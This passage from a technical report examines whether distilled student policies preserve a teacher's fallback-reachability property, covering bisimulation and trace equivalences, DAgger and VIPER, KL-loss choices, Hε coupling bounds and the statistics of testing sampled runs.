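Bisimulation is stricter than necessary about timing. A student that makes two decisions a second where its teacher makes one may take two steps in W for each of the teacher's. Browne and colleagues define a second equivalence that allows for this "stuttering". Two runs match if they can be cut into finite blocks so that the states in corresponding blocks are equivalent, even if the blocks differ in length. This equivalence preserves every CTL* formula that does not use the operator "at the next step", including AG EF fallback. If blocks could be infinite, a student could work forever at the point where its teacher's run moves on to the fallback and still count as equivalent. Abate and colleagues use this equivalence to reduce very large or infinite systems to small ones that satisfy the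 same formulas.

Bisimulation is too lenient in another respect, because it ignores probabilities. The student that retires with probability one in a billion per step has the same arrows as the teacher, so the two are bisimilar and agree on all of CTL*, even though their chances of retiring within ten steps are very different. To preserve such probabilities we need probabilistic bisimulation, which groups the states of both systems into classes and requires states in the same class to have the same total probability of moving into each class.

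### Between traces and bisimulation

Many notions of equal behaviour lie between trace equivalence, which equates the most systems, and bisimulation, which equates the fewest. Van Glabbeek ordered them this way in his linear time–branching time spectrum. A notion slightly stricter than trace equivalence also records where a system can stop. Failures equivalence is stricter still and records which actions a system may refuse after a given trace.

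The ends of the spectrum serve different aims. In *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics*, de Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues (2013) quote Tony Hoare on the contrast between CSP, his language for describing processes, and Robin Milner's CCS. Hoare wanted to treat as many processes as possible as equal and keep only the most essential distinctions, while CCS makes many more distinctions because it was meant as a framework for a family of models. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but anyone who needs AG EF fallback to carry over needs an equivalence that distinguishes the teacher from the trap student.

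Ready simulation, which also requires paired states to offer the same next actions, is much stricter than trace equivalence but can still miss a trap. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve's *Liveness, Fairness and Impossible Futures* gives an invented example of a phone that lets its owner redial for as long as his calls fail. A bug can corrupt the phone's data, after which every call fails. The company that certified the phone knew about the bug but approved the phone anyway, because it was equivalent to its specification under ready simulation. The corrupted phone passes because it always offers the same actions as a working phone whose calls happen to keep failing. The owner can try again or stop, and if he tries, the call fails. The trap student would not pass, because W offers the fallback as a next step and W′ does not. The phone's difference appears only over two steps, since after the corruption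 no attempt can lead to a connection.

Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve found that matching the systems' impossible futures is exactly strong enough to prevent this. An impossible future is a history paired with a set of continuations, where the system may be in a state after that history from which none of the continuations is possible. For the phone, the history is one failed attempt and the only continuation in the set is "try, then connect". The trap student has an impossible future that the teacher lacks, in which the history is two steps of *working* and the set contains every continuation that reaches the fallback.

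Two systems have the same impossible futures exactly when they agree on every property of the form "whenever this history has occurred, at least one of these continuations is possible". AG EF fallback is a combination of such properties, one for each history. Having the same impossible futures is strictly weaker than bisimilarity, so a student can inherit all these properties without being bisimilar to its teacher.

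Below that level, there are few options. Engineers usually want an equivalence to survive composition, so that replacing one component with an equivalent one leaves the whole system equivalent. This matters for a student that will work alongside operators and other machines. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve prove that any such equivalence preserves either all AG EF properties, only those they call testable, only safety properties, or only trivial ones. Trace equivalence preserves only the safety properties. A system passes one of their tests if success stays reachable throughout the test, so a passing system may still have runs that never reach success.

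### When matching traces is enough

Some conditions guarantee that a student with the same traces as its teacher also keeps AG EF fallback. The simplest is that the student has the same action probabilities as the teacher in every state the teacher can reach. The two closed loops are then identical, because they start in the same state, and in each state they reach, the same action probabilities and the same environment give the same distribution over next states. The student never enters a state that the teacher cannot reach, so its behaviour in those states does not matter. The condition must also hold in reachable states that never appeared in a log of the teacher's runs.

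The student and the teacher satisfy the same CTL* properties if they give positive probability to the same actions in each of those states, because the arrows then agree even if the probabilities differ. Two softmax policies that sample their actions meet this condition however badly the student has learned, unless rounding reduces some probability to zero. Whether AG EF fallback holds then depends only on the environment, not on the training. For example, if *rush* is available, a softmax teacher can already enter W′. The trap is new in the student only if the teacher's probability of rushing is exactly zero, perhaps because its designers blocked that action.

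#### Labels that determine the successor

Another condition is that no state in either system has two different successors with the same label. Each trace then belongs to exactly one run, and trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide. To prove this, we pair a student state with a teacher state if some sequence of labels leads to both. Each sequence leads to at most one state in each system, so the traces from that state are exactly those that can follow the sequence. Since the two systems have the same traces, paired states do too. If the student can step to a state labelled *fallback*, so can the teacher, and the two new states again form a pair. The same is true for every other label and in the other direction, so the pairs form a bisimulation. Van Glabbeek credits David Park with observing that all the equivalences in the spectrum coincide for systems of this kind.

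Both systems must meet the condition, but only the teacher does. In the teacher, the next label shows whether the machine has stayed in W or moved to F. In the trap student, a step from W to a state labelled *working* may lead to either W or W′. We could ensure that the condition holds by labelling every state with its full description. W and W′ would then have different labels, so the trap student would have a trace that the teacher lacks.

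If the policies and the environment are deterministic, each closed loop has only one run from the start state, so "all runs" and "some run" mean the same thing. Even trace inclusion is then sufficient, because the student's only trace must be the teacher's only trace. AG EF fallback here means that the run keeps returning to the fallback or stays there.

#### Finite Markov chains

The remaining condition takes the probabilities into account again. In a finite Markov chain, AG EF fallback holds exactly when the chain visits the fallback infinitely often with probability 1.

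In a finite closed loop, AG EF fallback holds exactly when the loop visits the fallback infinitely often with probability 1. Suppose that AG EF fallback holds. As the previous section showed, the loop then reaches the fallback with probability 1 from any reachable state. This includes the state that follows each visit, so with probability 1 the visits never end. Katoen presents a more general fairness theorem in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, which states that, with probability 1, a chain that visits a state infinitely often also visits every state reachable from it infinitely often. If AG EF fallback fails, the loop has a positive probability of reaching a state with no path to the fallback, so the probability of visiting the fallback infinitely often is below 1.

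Whether a run visits the fallback infinitely often depends only on its trace, so two finite chains with the same trace distribution (the same probabilities of producing traces) agree on AG EF fallback. The trap student has the same set of traces as the teacher but a different distribution. Like the machine that can jam, it retires with probability about 0.91 and otherwise works forever, which the teacher does with probability zero. The number of test runs needed to expose this difference is a sampling question.

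Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve prove a counterpart without probabilities. They assume fairness, meaning that no run can forever avoid a set of states that stays reachable throughout. In a finite Markov chain, this holds with probability 1 and need not be assumed. Under the fairness assumption, their claims that something will eventually happen reduce to claims that it always remains possible. They recommend verifying the possibility claims directly, because those claims don't depend on fairness.

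Even finite chains with the same trace distribution can differ in a possibility property. Suppose the early and late machines choose each of their branches with probability one half. Half of each machine's runs then end in the fallback and half in a jam, so their trace distributions are the same. But AG (cooling ⇒ EF fallback), "whenever the machine is cooling, it can still reach the fallback", holds for the late machine and fails for the early one, which cannot reach the fallback from C₂. If the teacher behaved like the late machine and the student like the early one, the student would lose this property even though it matched the teacher's trace distribution exactly.

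The restriction to finite chains is also essential. Suppose a machine has an unlimited wear level that starts at 1. At each step the level rises by one with probability 2/3 or falls by one with probability 1/3. The machine is labelled *working* until the level reaches zero, when it enters the fallback for good. The level can always drop to zero, so AG EF fallback holds, but the probability that it ever does is only 1/2. A second machine tosses a fair coin on its first step to decide whether its level will ever reach zero, and from then on uses the first machine's probabilities conditional on that outcome. The two machines have the same trace distribution. But if the coin decides that the level will never reach zero, the second machine has no route to the fallback, so it violates AG EF fallback.

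#### Memory and hidden state

For a policy with memory, such as a recurrent network, a state of the closed loop consists of the environment's state and the contents of the memory. Consider a student with one bit of memory, which starts at 0. While the bit is 0, the student has the teacher's action probabilities. Each time it works, the bit changes to 1 with probability 0.01, and from then on the student always works. The student matches the teacher exactly when queried with fresh memory. But W with the bit at 1 is a trap, like W′, even though the environment contains no trap.

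The condition that labels determine the successor fails here, because even a full description of the environment's state does not show whether the bit has changed. It is also no longer enough to compare action probabilities in each environment state. We would have to compare them after each history of observations. Hidden state in the environment, such as wear that no sensor measures, also makes the condition fail.

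Memory is less of a problem if the labels determine its contents. For example, a student might count its steps and never retire the machine after the hundredth step. The teacher has traces in which the machine retires later and the student does not, so comparing their traces reveals the difference. The finite-chain result still applies if the memory has finitely many possible contents, as any digital memory of fixed size does. It does not apply to an idealised policy that remembers its entire history, because the closed loop then has infinitely many states, like the machine with unlimited wear.

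## How distillation errors grow in the closed loop

A student that matched its teacher's action probabilities in every reachable state would inherit all the teacher's properties. Training only brings the student closer to that match, by lowering an average loss over sampled states. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that engineers can choose separately whose runs supply the states and which loss compares the two policies in each state. The choice of states determines where the student's behaviour stays unconstrained, while the loss determines which errors incur little penalty in the states that training covers.

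### Whose states the student learns from

Behavioural cloning is the basic form of distillation, in which the student trains only on a log of the teacher's own runs. The log has no entries for states that the teacher avoids. In the five-state machine, a teacher that always cools when the machine is hot never enters the critical state X, so the student's action in X depends on how its network generalises from other states. If the student works even once when it should cool, it may enter X without any training on what to do there. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in language models, where the state is the text so far. A student that trains only on its teacher's texts gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

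DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", adds the states that the student visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set it out as a loop:

1. Train a first student by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the current student and record what the teacher would do in each state it visits.
3. Add these records to all the earlier ones and train a new student on the whole collection.
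4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the student that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the teacher can choose some of the actions, because a poor first student may visit states that later students never see. With DAgger, a single run that overheats the machine puts X into the training data. But the teacher's advice for X may be poor if the teacher rarely visited X in training. Even good advice can't rule out a jam once the machine is in X.

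VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), adapts DAgger to students that are decision trees. Such a tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation and ends in a leaf that names an action, which makes it easier to verify than a network. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes the procedure, each round runs the previous tree, labels the visited states with the teacher's actions and adds them to the data. VIPER then resamples the data, giving each state s the weight

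V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from s, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and following the teacher afterwards. The weight is therefore the most that one wrong action in s could cost. CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, fits a tree to the resampled data, and VIPER finally returns the best tree from all rounds. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), these trees are significantly smaller than DAgger's.

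The weights measure reward rather than reachability, so if working and retiring earn almost the same reward, W gets a low weight even though the only exit is from W. Each leaf also names only one action. If the teacher works 90% of the time in W, the leaf for W will name *work*, and the tree will behave like the greedy student.

### The Hε bound

We can limit how far apart the two closed loops can drift in H steps with a technique called coupling. (Here H is a number of steps, not the hot state.) We run teacher and student side by side from the same start state with shared random numbers, so that they choose the same action as often as their probabilities allow and the environment responds identically to identical actions. Each run on its own still has its usual distribution.

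As long as the actions agree, both runs are in the same state. Let εₜ be the probability that the policies disagree in the state at step t, and ε the average of εₜ over the H steps. The first disagreement comes at step t with probability at most εₜ, so the probability of any disagreement within H steps is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H = Hε.

An event that depends only on these H steps, such as a crash, has the same outcome in both runs unless they have disagreed. For any such event E,

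|P_teacher(E) − P_student(E)| ≤ Hε.

For stochastic policies, the lowest possible probability of disagreement in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, ½ Σₐ |p_T(a) − p_S(a)|. In W, this minimum is 0.1 for the teacher and the greedy student.

The bound is valid whether we measure ε on the teacher's states or the student's, because the argument depends only on the first disagreement, and the two runs visit the same states until then. But the two values of ε can be very different. Over 200 steps, the greedy student stays in W, so ε on its states is 0.1 and the bound is 20. The teacher spends only about ten steps in W, so ε on its states is about 0.005 and the bound is about 1. The smaller bound is exact here, because the teacher almost certainly retires within 200 steps and the student never does. In either case, the states must come from complete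 H-step runs of one of the two policies, with the start states of the real task. The states DAgger collects don't meet this condition, because they come from a mix of runs by many earlier students.

### Why summed costs can grow with H²

A disagreement can change the outcome of an event at most once, but it can add to a running cost at every later step. If each step costs between 0 and 1, two runs that disagree can differ in total cost by up to H. They disagree with probability at most Hε, so the expected totals differ by at most H²ε. Ross and colleagues give this bound for behavioural cloning, with ε measured on the teacher's states, and note that some tasks reach this quadratic growth in H. They also quote a formula from an earlier sequence-prediction example. Under that formula, a predictor that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output can make about 29 mistakes in 100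 steps when given its own.

If ε is measured on the student's states instead, the extra cost is at most uHε, where u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with H. But a mistake that permanently jams a machine can add cost at every remaining step. In that case u grows with H, and the bound is quadratic again.

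DAgger's guarantee has the form uHε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average loss any student of the chosen kind could achieve on all the collected states. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so VIPER uses the same loop without the guarantee. The VIPER paper does prove that a tree's average loss per step, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the difference between the teacher's return and the tree's. A tree with a low enough loss therefore earns a return close to the teacher's, but the proof does not ensure that training finds such a tree.

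Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to handle. Two networks almost never output exactly the same angle, so ε is close to 1 and the coupling argument gives no useful limit. We have to follow the size of the deviation instead, and each step can multiply it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system is stable both by itself and under the teacher's control, because of feedback between the system and the imperfect student. Teacher data that covers many states avoids the problem, and preliminary evidence suggests that more complex kinds of policy can too. For discrete actions, by contrast, changing the loss alone can remove the harmful dependence on the number of steps, according to 2024 work cited in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield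 Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

### What the bound gives in practice

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports decision trees for drone teams that agreed with the original networks on 97.9% of held-out decisions. That gives ε = 0.021, so for runs of H = 200 steps the bound Hε is 4.2. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous.

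To limit the difference to 0.01 over 200 steps, we need

ε ≤ 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005,

or a fidelity of 99.995%. That is one disagreement in 20,000 decisions, 420 times fewer than the trees had. A cleverer proof that the runs stay together would not help much. If disagreements occurred independently at a rate of 0.021 per step, the chance of at least one in 200 steps would be 1 − 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 98.6%. The runs would almost always separate, and the question would be whether the separation matters. In simulation it mattered little for collisions, whose probability differed by only 0.1 percentage points between trees and networks. That small difference is a measurement on one task, however, and does not follow from the fidelity score.

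### Non-divergent path length

An average rate of disagreement does not show how the disagreements are distributed. At a rate of 0.021, a 200-step run contains 4.2 of them on average. If they all fall in one run out of twenty, the other 95% of runs match the teacher from start to finish. If they are spread evenly, almost no run does. Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, therefore propose a different measure for deterministic policies. The non-divergent path length of a student π on a teacher's run with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, … is

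max { t : π(sₙ) = aₙ for every n ≤ t },

or 0 if the first actions already differ. It counts the steps before the student first departs from the teacher. Abdelzad and colleagues prove that its expected value is the same on the teacher's runs as on the student's, for the reason that makes the coupling argument work. The measure also gives a tighter bound, since the probability of an event within H steps can differ by at most the chance that the path length is below H, which never exceeds Hε.

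By this standard, methods with accuracy guarantees can do worse than plain cloning. Abdelzad and colleagues distilled a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, the standard CartPole task, into decision trees. They gave each method the same total amount of training data, repeated each distillation ten times and estimated the errors from 10,000 runs. The DAgger and VIPER trees had much higher error rates than the cloned trees, with pronounced peaks in the first 20 steps. Those early steps matter because the original VIPER study verified its CartPole tree over only ten steps. Trees cloned from runs cut off after 40 steps did even better than the other cloned trees. DAgger and VIPER probably did worse because a small tree can check only a limited number of conditions, and both methods use some of those checks on states that the teacher never visits.

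Their own algorithm, non-divergent imitation, trains on the beginning of each teacher run, up to and including the first state where the current student would choose a different action. As the student improves, these beginnings get longer. In 50 experiments on each of three tasks, with 25 new runs in each of 40 rounds, it generally achieved longer non-divergent paths than cloning. The difference was greatest in the video game Pong, where a run lasts about 1,600 steps. The cloned trees' average non-divergent path fell to nearly zero steps, while the new algorithm's was still getting longer after 40 rounds. The trees' only input was seven numbers extracted from the game's images, so different situations could produce identical inputs. Earlier trees played adequately despite this limit, so a student can earn a good return even if it departs from its teacher almost immediately.

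When a student matches its teacher for the first H steps, results about those steps transfer to it, but the match doesn't help once the student departs from the teacher's path. Training only on that path leaves the student's later decisions as unconstrained as cloning does. AG EF fallback requires that from every state the student can reach, including these later ones, it can still get to the fallback. A student that follows its teacher for 1,000 steps and then enters a trap therefore still violates it.

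### The jump at zero probability

Even a small Hε would not guarantee that AG EF fallback holds, because the formula has no deadline and its truth depends on whether a probability is zero. The table covers different values of q, the probability that a student retires in W.

| q | Average number of steps before retirement | Chance of fallback within 200 steps | Chance of fallback eventually | AG EF fallback |
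|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | almost 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 1 | yes |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | never retires | 0 | 0 | no |

As q falls, the chance of retiring within 200 steps shrinks smoothly to zero, as the bound requires. The chance of ever retiring is 1 for every positive q but 0 at q = 0. Policies with q = 0.000001 and q = 0 disagree once in a million steps, so the probability of any event within 200 steps differs by at most 0.0002. That is well within the target of 0.01, yet only the first policy satisfies AG EF fallback.

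A student loses one of the teacher's exits from a state only if it disagrees with the teacher there by at least the teacher's probability of taking that exit. A strict enough limit on disagreement in every reachable state would therefore preserve the exits. But fidelity limits only the average disagreement, and rarely visited states barely affect that average. Even a separate limit for each state can't prevent the student from gaining a way into a trap, unless the limit is zero. If the trap student rushes with probability δ, it disagrees with the teacher in W at a rate of δ. However small δ is, if it is above zero, the student can reach W′ and AG EF fallback fails.

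### Which losses remove rare actions

The choice of loss affects both dangers, losing an exit and gaining a trap. The KL divergence from the start of the report, which weights each action by the teacher's probability, is also called forward KL. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability instead:

Σₐ p_S(a) · ln( p_S(a) / p_T(a) ).

The table gives the loss in W for three students. The last column is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's top action.

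| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Top-action loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the teacher | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Student that never retires | infinite | 0.105 | 0 |
| Trap student, which rushes with probability 0.01 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.117 |

Forward KL gives an infinite penalty for losing an exit but only a small one for gaining a rare dangerous action. Reverse KL does the opposite. If the teacher retires with a small probability p, reverse KL penalises dropping the exit by −ln(1 − p), which is roughly p, so the penalty is smaller for rarer exits. Forward KL protects the exit only if it is computed from the teacher's actual probabilities. If the log contains only sampled actions, and the teacher retires once in a million steps, a log of 100,000 visits to W has a 90% chance of containing no retirement.

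An exact copy minimises both KL losses, so the choice between them matters when the student cannot copy the teacher or starts far from it. Zucchet and Linderman studied how this choice affects entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability more evenly. They prove that at an optimum of forward KL, the average entropy of a student with a softmax output equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence. A student that falls short of its teacher therefore spreads its probability too widely. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but can raise it when the teacher is too hard to imitate. They also trained a small language model, whose actions are tokens (pieces of text), on mathematics problems with three larger teachers. For every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the states came from the teacher or the student. The source of the states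 had an effect two to three times smaller than the choice of loss.

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured how much variety reverse KL removes. On a set of competition problems, their teacher had high entropy at 18.5% of the tokens it wrote, and their student at 6.8%. To counter this, they added forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the student's size.

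This remedy preserves variety where the teacher's entropy is high, but a rare exit typically occurs where it is low. In W, the entropy is only about 0.33, so training there would still use reverse KL alone. The added term also covers only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens. It is lowest when the student puts all its probability on those 16, which would leave none for an exit ranked seventeenth. Such cut-offs are common because they save computation, but they remove forward KL's protection for every action they exclude.

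A student can also stop taking an action that is just as good as the alternatives. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) tested self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student itself, given a correct answer as extra input. In a toy task with 100 actions, two groups of actions were equally rewarded, but the student abandoned one group entirely. The group that was slightly more likely at the start supplied more of the correct answers, which made it even more likely. A penalty for departing from the original policy did not stop this at any strength tested.

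Switching to forward KL can cause other problems. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), a language model trained with forward KL on its own texts became unstable after about 50 steps, and its score on competition mathematics fell towards zero. Reverse KL gave the best and most stable results. But Zucchet and Linderman saw reverse KL cause a collapse in self-distillation. So neither direction is reliably better for performance, and engineers who choose reverse KL for stability accept a greater risk that the distilled policy will lose rare actions.

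Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, show that common training methods can fail even at minimising reverse KL. They construct a two-step task with two candidate students, one nearly perfect and one bad. The bad student often visits a state that the good one would handle poorly but almost never reaches. A method that compares both on the bad student's runs, as DAgger-style training can, may keep the bad student indefinitely. Their algorithm corrects this by giving less weight to states that the candidate would rarely visit and by capping the loss from any single run. The resulting student's divergence from the teacher over whole runs is at most a constant factor times the lowest that any candidate can achieve, plus an error that shrinks as the number of runs grows. The factor depends on how unevenly the divergence is spread over runs.

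How much the teacher reveals also matters. Some methods ask the teacher only for the probability of the action the student chose. Liu and colleagues prove that learning from the student's own runs can then take many more runs, by a factor that can grow with the number of actions. Suppose a student always works in W and learns only that the teacher works there with probability 0.9. If the machine has several other actions, the student cannot tell that the remaining 0.1 belongs to *retire*, the teacher's exit.

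## What sampled behaviour can and cannot show

Engineers who test a finished student see only the runs it happens to produce, and each run stops after finitely many steps. Such runs can refute some properties and prove others. One crash refutes AG ¬crash (no run ever crashes), but a million runs without a crash don't prove it. One retirement proves EF fallback at the start state (some run from there reaches fallback), but runs without a retirement can't refute it, however many there are, because the next one might retire.

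The table assumes that engineers see the labels along each run but have no model of the system.

| Property | Can one finite run refute it? | Can one finite run confirm it? | What many runs add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG ¬crash | yes | no | an upper limit on the crash rate |
| Fallback within k steps of every request | yes | no | an upper limit on the rate of late exits |
| EF fallback at the start | no | yes | if no run gets there, an upper limit on the chance of getting there in that time |
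| Fallback within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9 | no | no | an estimate of the probability |
| Fallback eventually with probability at least 0.9 | no | no | a lower limit on the probability |
| AG EF fallback | no | no | nothing without further assumptions |

### Why no set of runs settles AG EF fallback

Suppose a student satisfies AG EF fallback and passes a test of a million runs of 200 steps each. Now change it so that at every step it enters a trap with probability 10⁻¹². The changed student violates the formula. By the coupling argument from the previous section, the probability of any test result changes by at most

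1,000,000 × 200 × 10⁻¹² = 0.0002.

Any rule for accepting a student based on its sampled behaviour will accept the changed student almost as often as the original. A bigger test doesn't help, because the situations where the changed student behaves unsafely can be rarer still.

Conversely, if a student violates the formula, we can give every state without a route to the fallback an exit that the student takes with probability 10⁻¹² per step. The student then satisfies AG EF fallback, but its test results hardly change. So even a very long run of *working* does not refute the formula.

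With extra knowledge about the system, a single run can settle whether AG EF fallback holds. If engineers know from the machine's design that a jam is permanent, one run into J refutes the property. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic and the log records the complete state, including any memory, one run is enough once a state repeats, because the run must then repeat the same cycle forever. Exhaustive checking relies on much more knowledge, namely a full model of the closed loop.

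If a run ends in the fallback, every state it passed through had a route to the fallback, because the run took one. Doubt remains about states that no run visited and about runs that were still working when the test stopped.

### The rule of three

For a property that a single run can refute, the statistics are simple. If a student crashes in a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all avoid a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 5% when

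n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the solution is p ≈ 3/n. After n runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 1% after 300 failure-free runs and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% confidence level means that a student whose failure rate is above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The chance that a student which has passed is safe is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many of the students tested are unsafe. A limit of 0.1% per run can still allow a lot of harm. For example, 3,000 clean test flights would be consistent with 100 crashes when a fleet of drones makes 100,000 flights.

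The rule requires independent runs that start from the same mix of situations as runs in service, and a student that stays the same throughout. Engineers can't claim the limit if they retrain the student after each failure and repeat the same runs until all of them pass. The rule also requires labels that show every failure, but the labels don't show when a machine loses its exit and carries on working.

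### Telling the trap student from its teacher

The trap student occasionally rushes from W into W′, a state that looks the same but has no exit. Suppose that at each step in W it retires with probability 0.1, rushes with probability 0.0001 and otherwise works. The machine leaves W only by retiring or rushing, so the chance that it ever enters W′ is 0.0001/0.1001, or about 0.1%. Since finite chains that disagree on AG EF fallback have different trace distributions, enough runs will distinguish this student from its teacher, though the number needed depends on how long each run lasts.

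In a 20-step test, 0.9²⁰, or 12.158%, of teacher runs are still working at the end. Of the student runs, 0.8999²⁰, or 12.131%, are still in W and another 0.088% are in W′, for a total of 12.218%. The engineers must detect a gap of 0.061 percentage points.

In n runs, the observed share varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.107/n), where 0.107 is the share of runs still working times the share that have retired. Suppose the engineers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching the trap student. The gap must then be about 2.49 standard deviations, so they need

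n ≈ 0.107 × (2.49 / 0.000608)² ≈ 1.8 million runs.

The engineers need 3.1 million runs for a 95% chance of catching it. Recording the exact step at which each run retires helps very little, reducing the 1.8 million to about 1.65 million. These figures assume the engineers know the teacher's rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from runs as well, they need about twice as many runs of each policy.

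The difference is far easier to detect with runs of up to 200 steps. The teacher is still working at the end with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion, while the student is still working in about 0.1% of runs. A single student run that lasts all 200 steps is therefore almost conclusive evidence that the two differ, and by the rule of three, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one. The longer test also takes fewer steps in total, about 31,000 instead of 27 million, because it
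 needs far fewer runs and most of them still end early, which raises the average length only from 8.8 steps to 10.2.

Such a run shows that the student retires less reliably than the teacher, but it does not refute AG EF fallback, because a student that escaped from W′ once in a billion steps would produce almost the same results.

### Choosing the length of a test

The engineers could choose 200 steps because they knew that a healthy machine retires with probability 0.1 per step. Healthy runs that last 66 steps are about as common as trapped ones, and soon after that most of the remaining runs are trapped. If a healthy machine retired with probability 0.001 per step, 82% of its runs would still be working after 200 steps, and the engineers would need about 21,000 steps for an equally clear result.

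So they need to know how slowly a healthy system may reach the fallback, and also how rarely the student may enter a trap, so that they can choose the number of runs. In a finite system, the number of states and the smallest positive transition probability give limits on both, but these limits can be too loose to be useful. The trap student's closed loop has three states, and its smallest positive probability is 0.0001. From these two facts alone, we can conclude only that a state with a route to the fallback gets there within two steps with probability at least 0.0001², or one in a hundred million. To guarantee from this limit that the chance of a healthy run still working at the end is below one in a million, each run would have to last almost three billion steps. The limit also gets rapidly worse as the number of states grows, because the shortest route to the fallback may pass through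 nearly all of them.

### Tests that copy a state

Running systems longer or more often can only help distinguish them if their traces have different probabilities. In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes*, Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager (2007) treated a test as a statistical hypothesis test on finitely many observations. They proved, for a broad class of probabilistic systems, that some such test can distinguish two systems if and only if their trace distributions differ. The early and late machines have the same trace distribution, so ordinary runs can't distinguish them, even though the early machine's outcome (fallback or jam) is settled before it starts cooling and the late machine's is settled afterwards.

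A tester who can copy the machine mid-run can tell the early machine from the late one. The tester runs the machine until it is cooling, makes two copies and lets both continue. In the late machine, each copy makes its own random choice, so both reach the fallback with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. The early machine made its choice before it was copied, so both copies reach the fallback with probability ½. *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005) uses an example of the same form to show why tests need branches.

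#### Bisimulation as what a tester can detect

Testing theory usually pictures a system as a black box with a button for each action. When pressed, a button either goes down and changes the hidden state, or stays up. In *Observation Equivalence as a Testing Equivalence*, Abramsky (1987) proved that testers who can combine two abilities can tell two systems apart exactly when the systems are not bisimilar. The first ability is local, which means testers can copy the system at any point and observe which buttons go down on a copy. The second is global, which means they can establish what happens across all the ways the system might respond.

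The global ability is hard to justify in practice. Robin Milner had earlier imagined that the weather determines a system's choices. If the weather has finitely many states and the tester controls it, the tester can repeat each experiment in each state and so see every response. But this limits the system to as many responses as there are weather states. Critics objected that global experiments reveal behaviour that no real observer could see.

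Kim Larsen and Arne Skou used probability instead. If each response has some positive probability, a tester who repeats an experiment often enough can be as confident as needed that they have seen them all. The tester can also estimate how likely each response is, so the equivalence that matches this kind of testing is probabilistic bisimulation.

As van Breugel and colleagues formulate them, the tests have a simple structure. If P(x, t) is the probability that state x passes test t, then:

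- the empty test always succeeds;
- "press a, then run t" succeeds with probability Σ_y μₐ(x, y) · P(y, t), where μₐ(x, y) is the probability that pressing a in x leads to y;
- "make two copies and run t₁ on one and t₂ on the other" succeeds with probability P(x, t₁) · P(x, t₂).

In a closed loop without buttons, "press a" can mean "take one step and see the label a". Two states are probabilistically bisimilar exactly when they pass every test of this form with the same probability.

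Larsen and Skou's original 1991 theorem assumed that all transition probabilities are whole multiples of some fixed ε > 0 (the *minimal deviation assumption*) and that the tester could record failures as well as successes. Van Breugel and colleagues removed both assumptions and extended the result to continuous state spaces. Deng and Feng's *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence* later gave an elementary proof for systems with finitely many states.

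The assumption that every probability is a multiple of ε still matters to anyone running the tests. It means that any possible step into a trap has a probability of at least ε, so such steps cannot be made arbitrarily rare. The stronger theorem does not need the assumption because it compares exact probabilities of passing, which testers cannot determine from a finite number of repetitions.

#### What copying adds for the fallback

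A tester can save and restore the state of a simulator, but not of a drone in flight. The saved state has to include the policy's memory. If a student had a memory bit that disabled its exit, and the tester restored only the environment and reset the bit, the exit would appear to work.

Engineers can test EF fallback, the inner part of AG EF fallback, on a sample of the student's states. They save the student's state at a random moment in each of n runs and let m copies continue from each checkpoint. If any copy reaches the fallback, that proves EF fallback at its checkpoint. If this happens at all n checkpoints, the rule of three limits the share of all such checkpoints that have no path to the fallback to about 3/n. If no copy from a checkpoint reaches the fallback, EF fallback remains in doubt there, because each copy's chance of reaching it in the time allowed could still be about 3/m.

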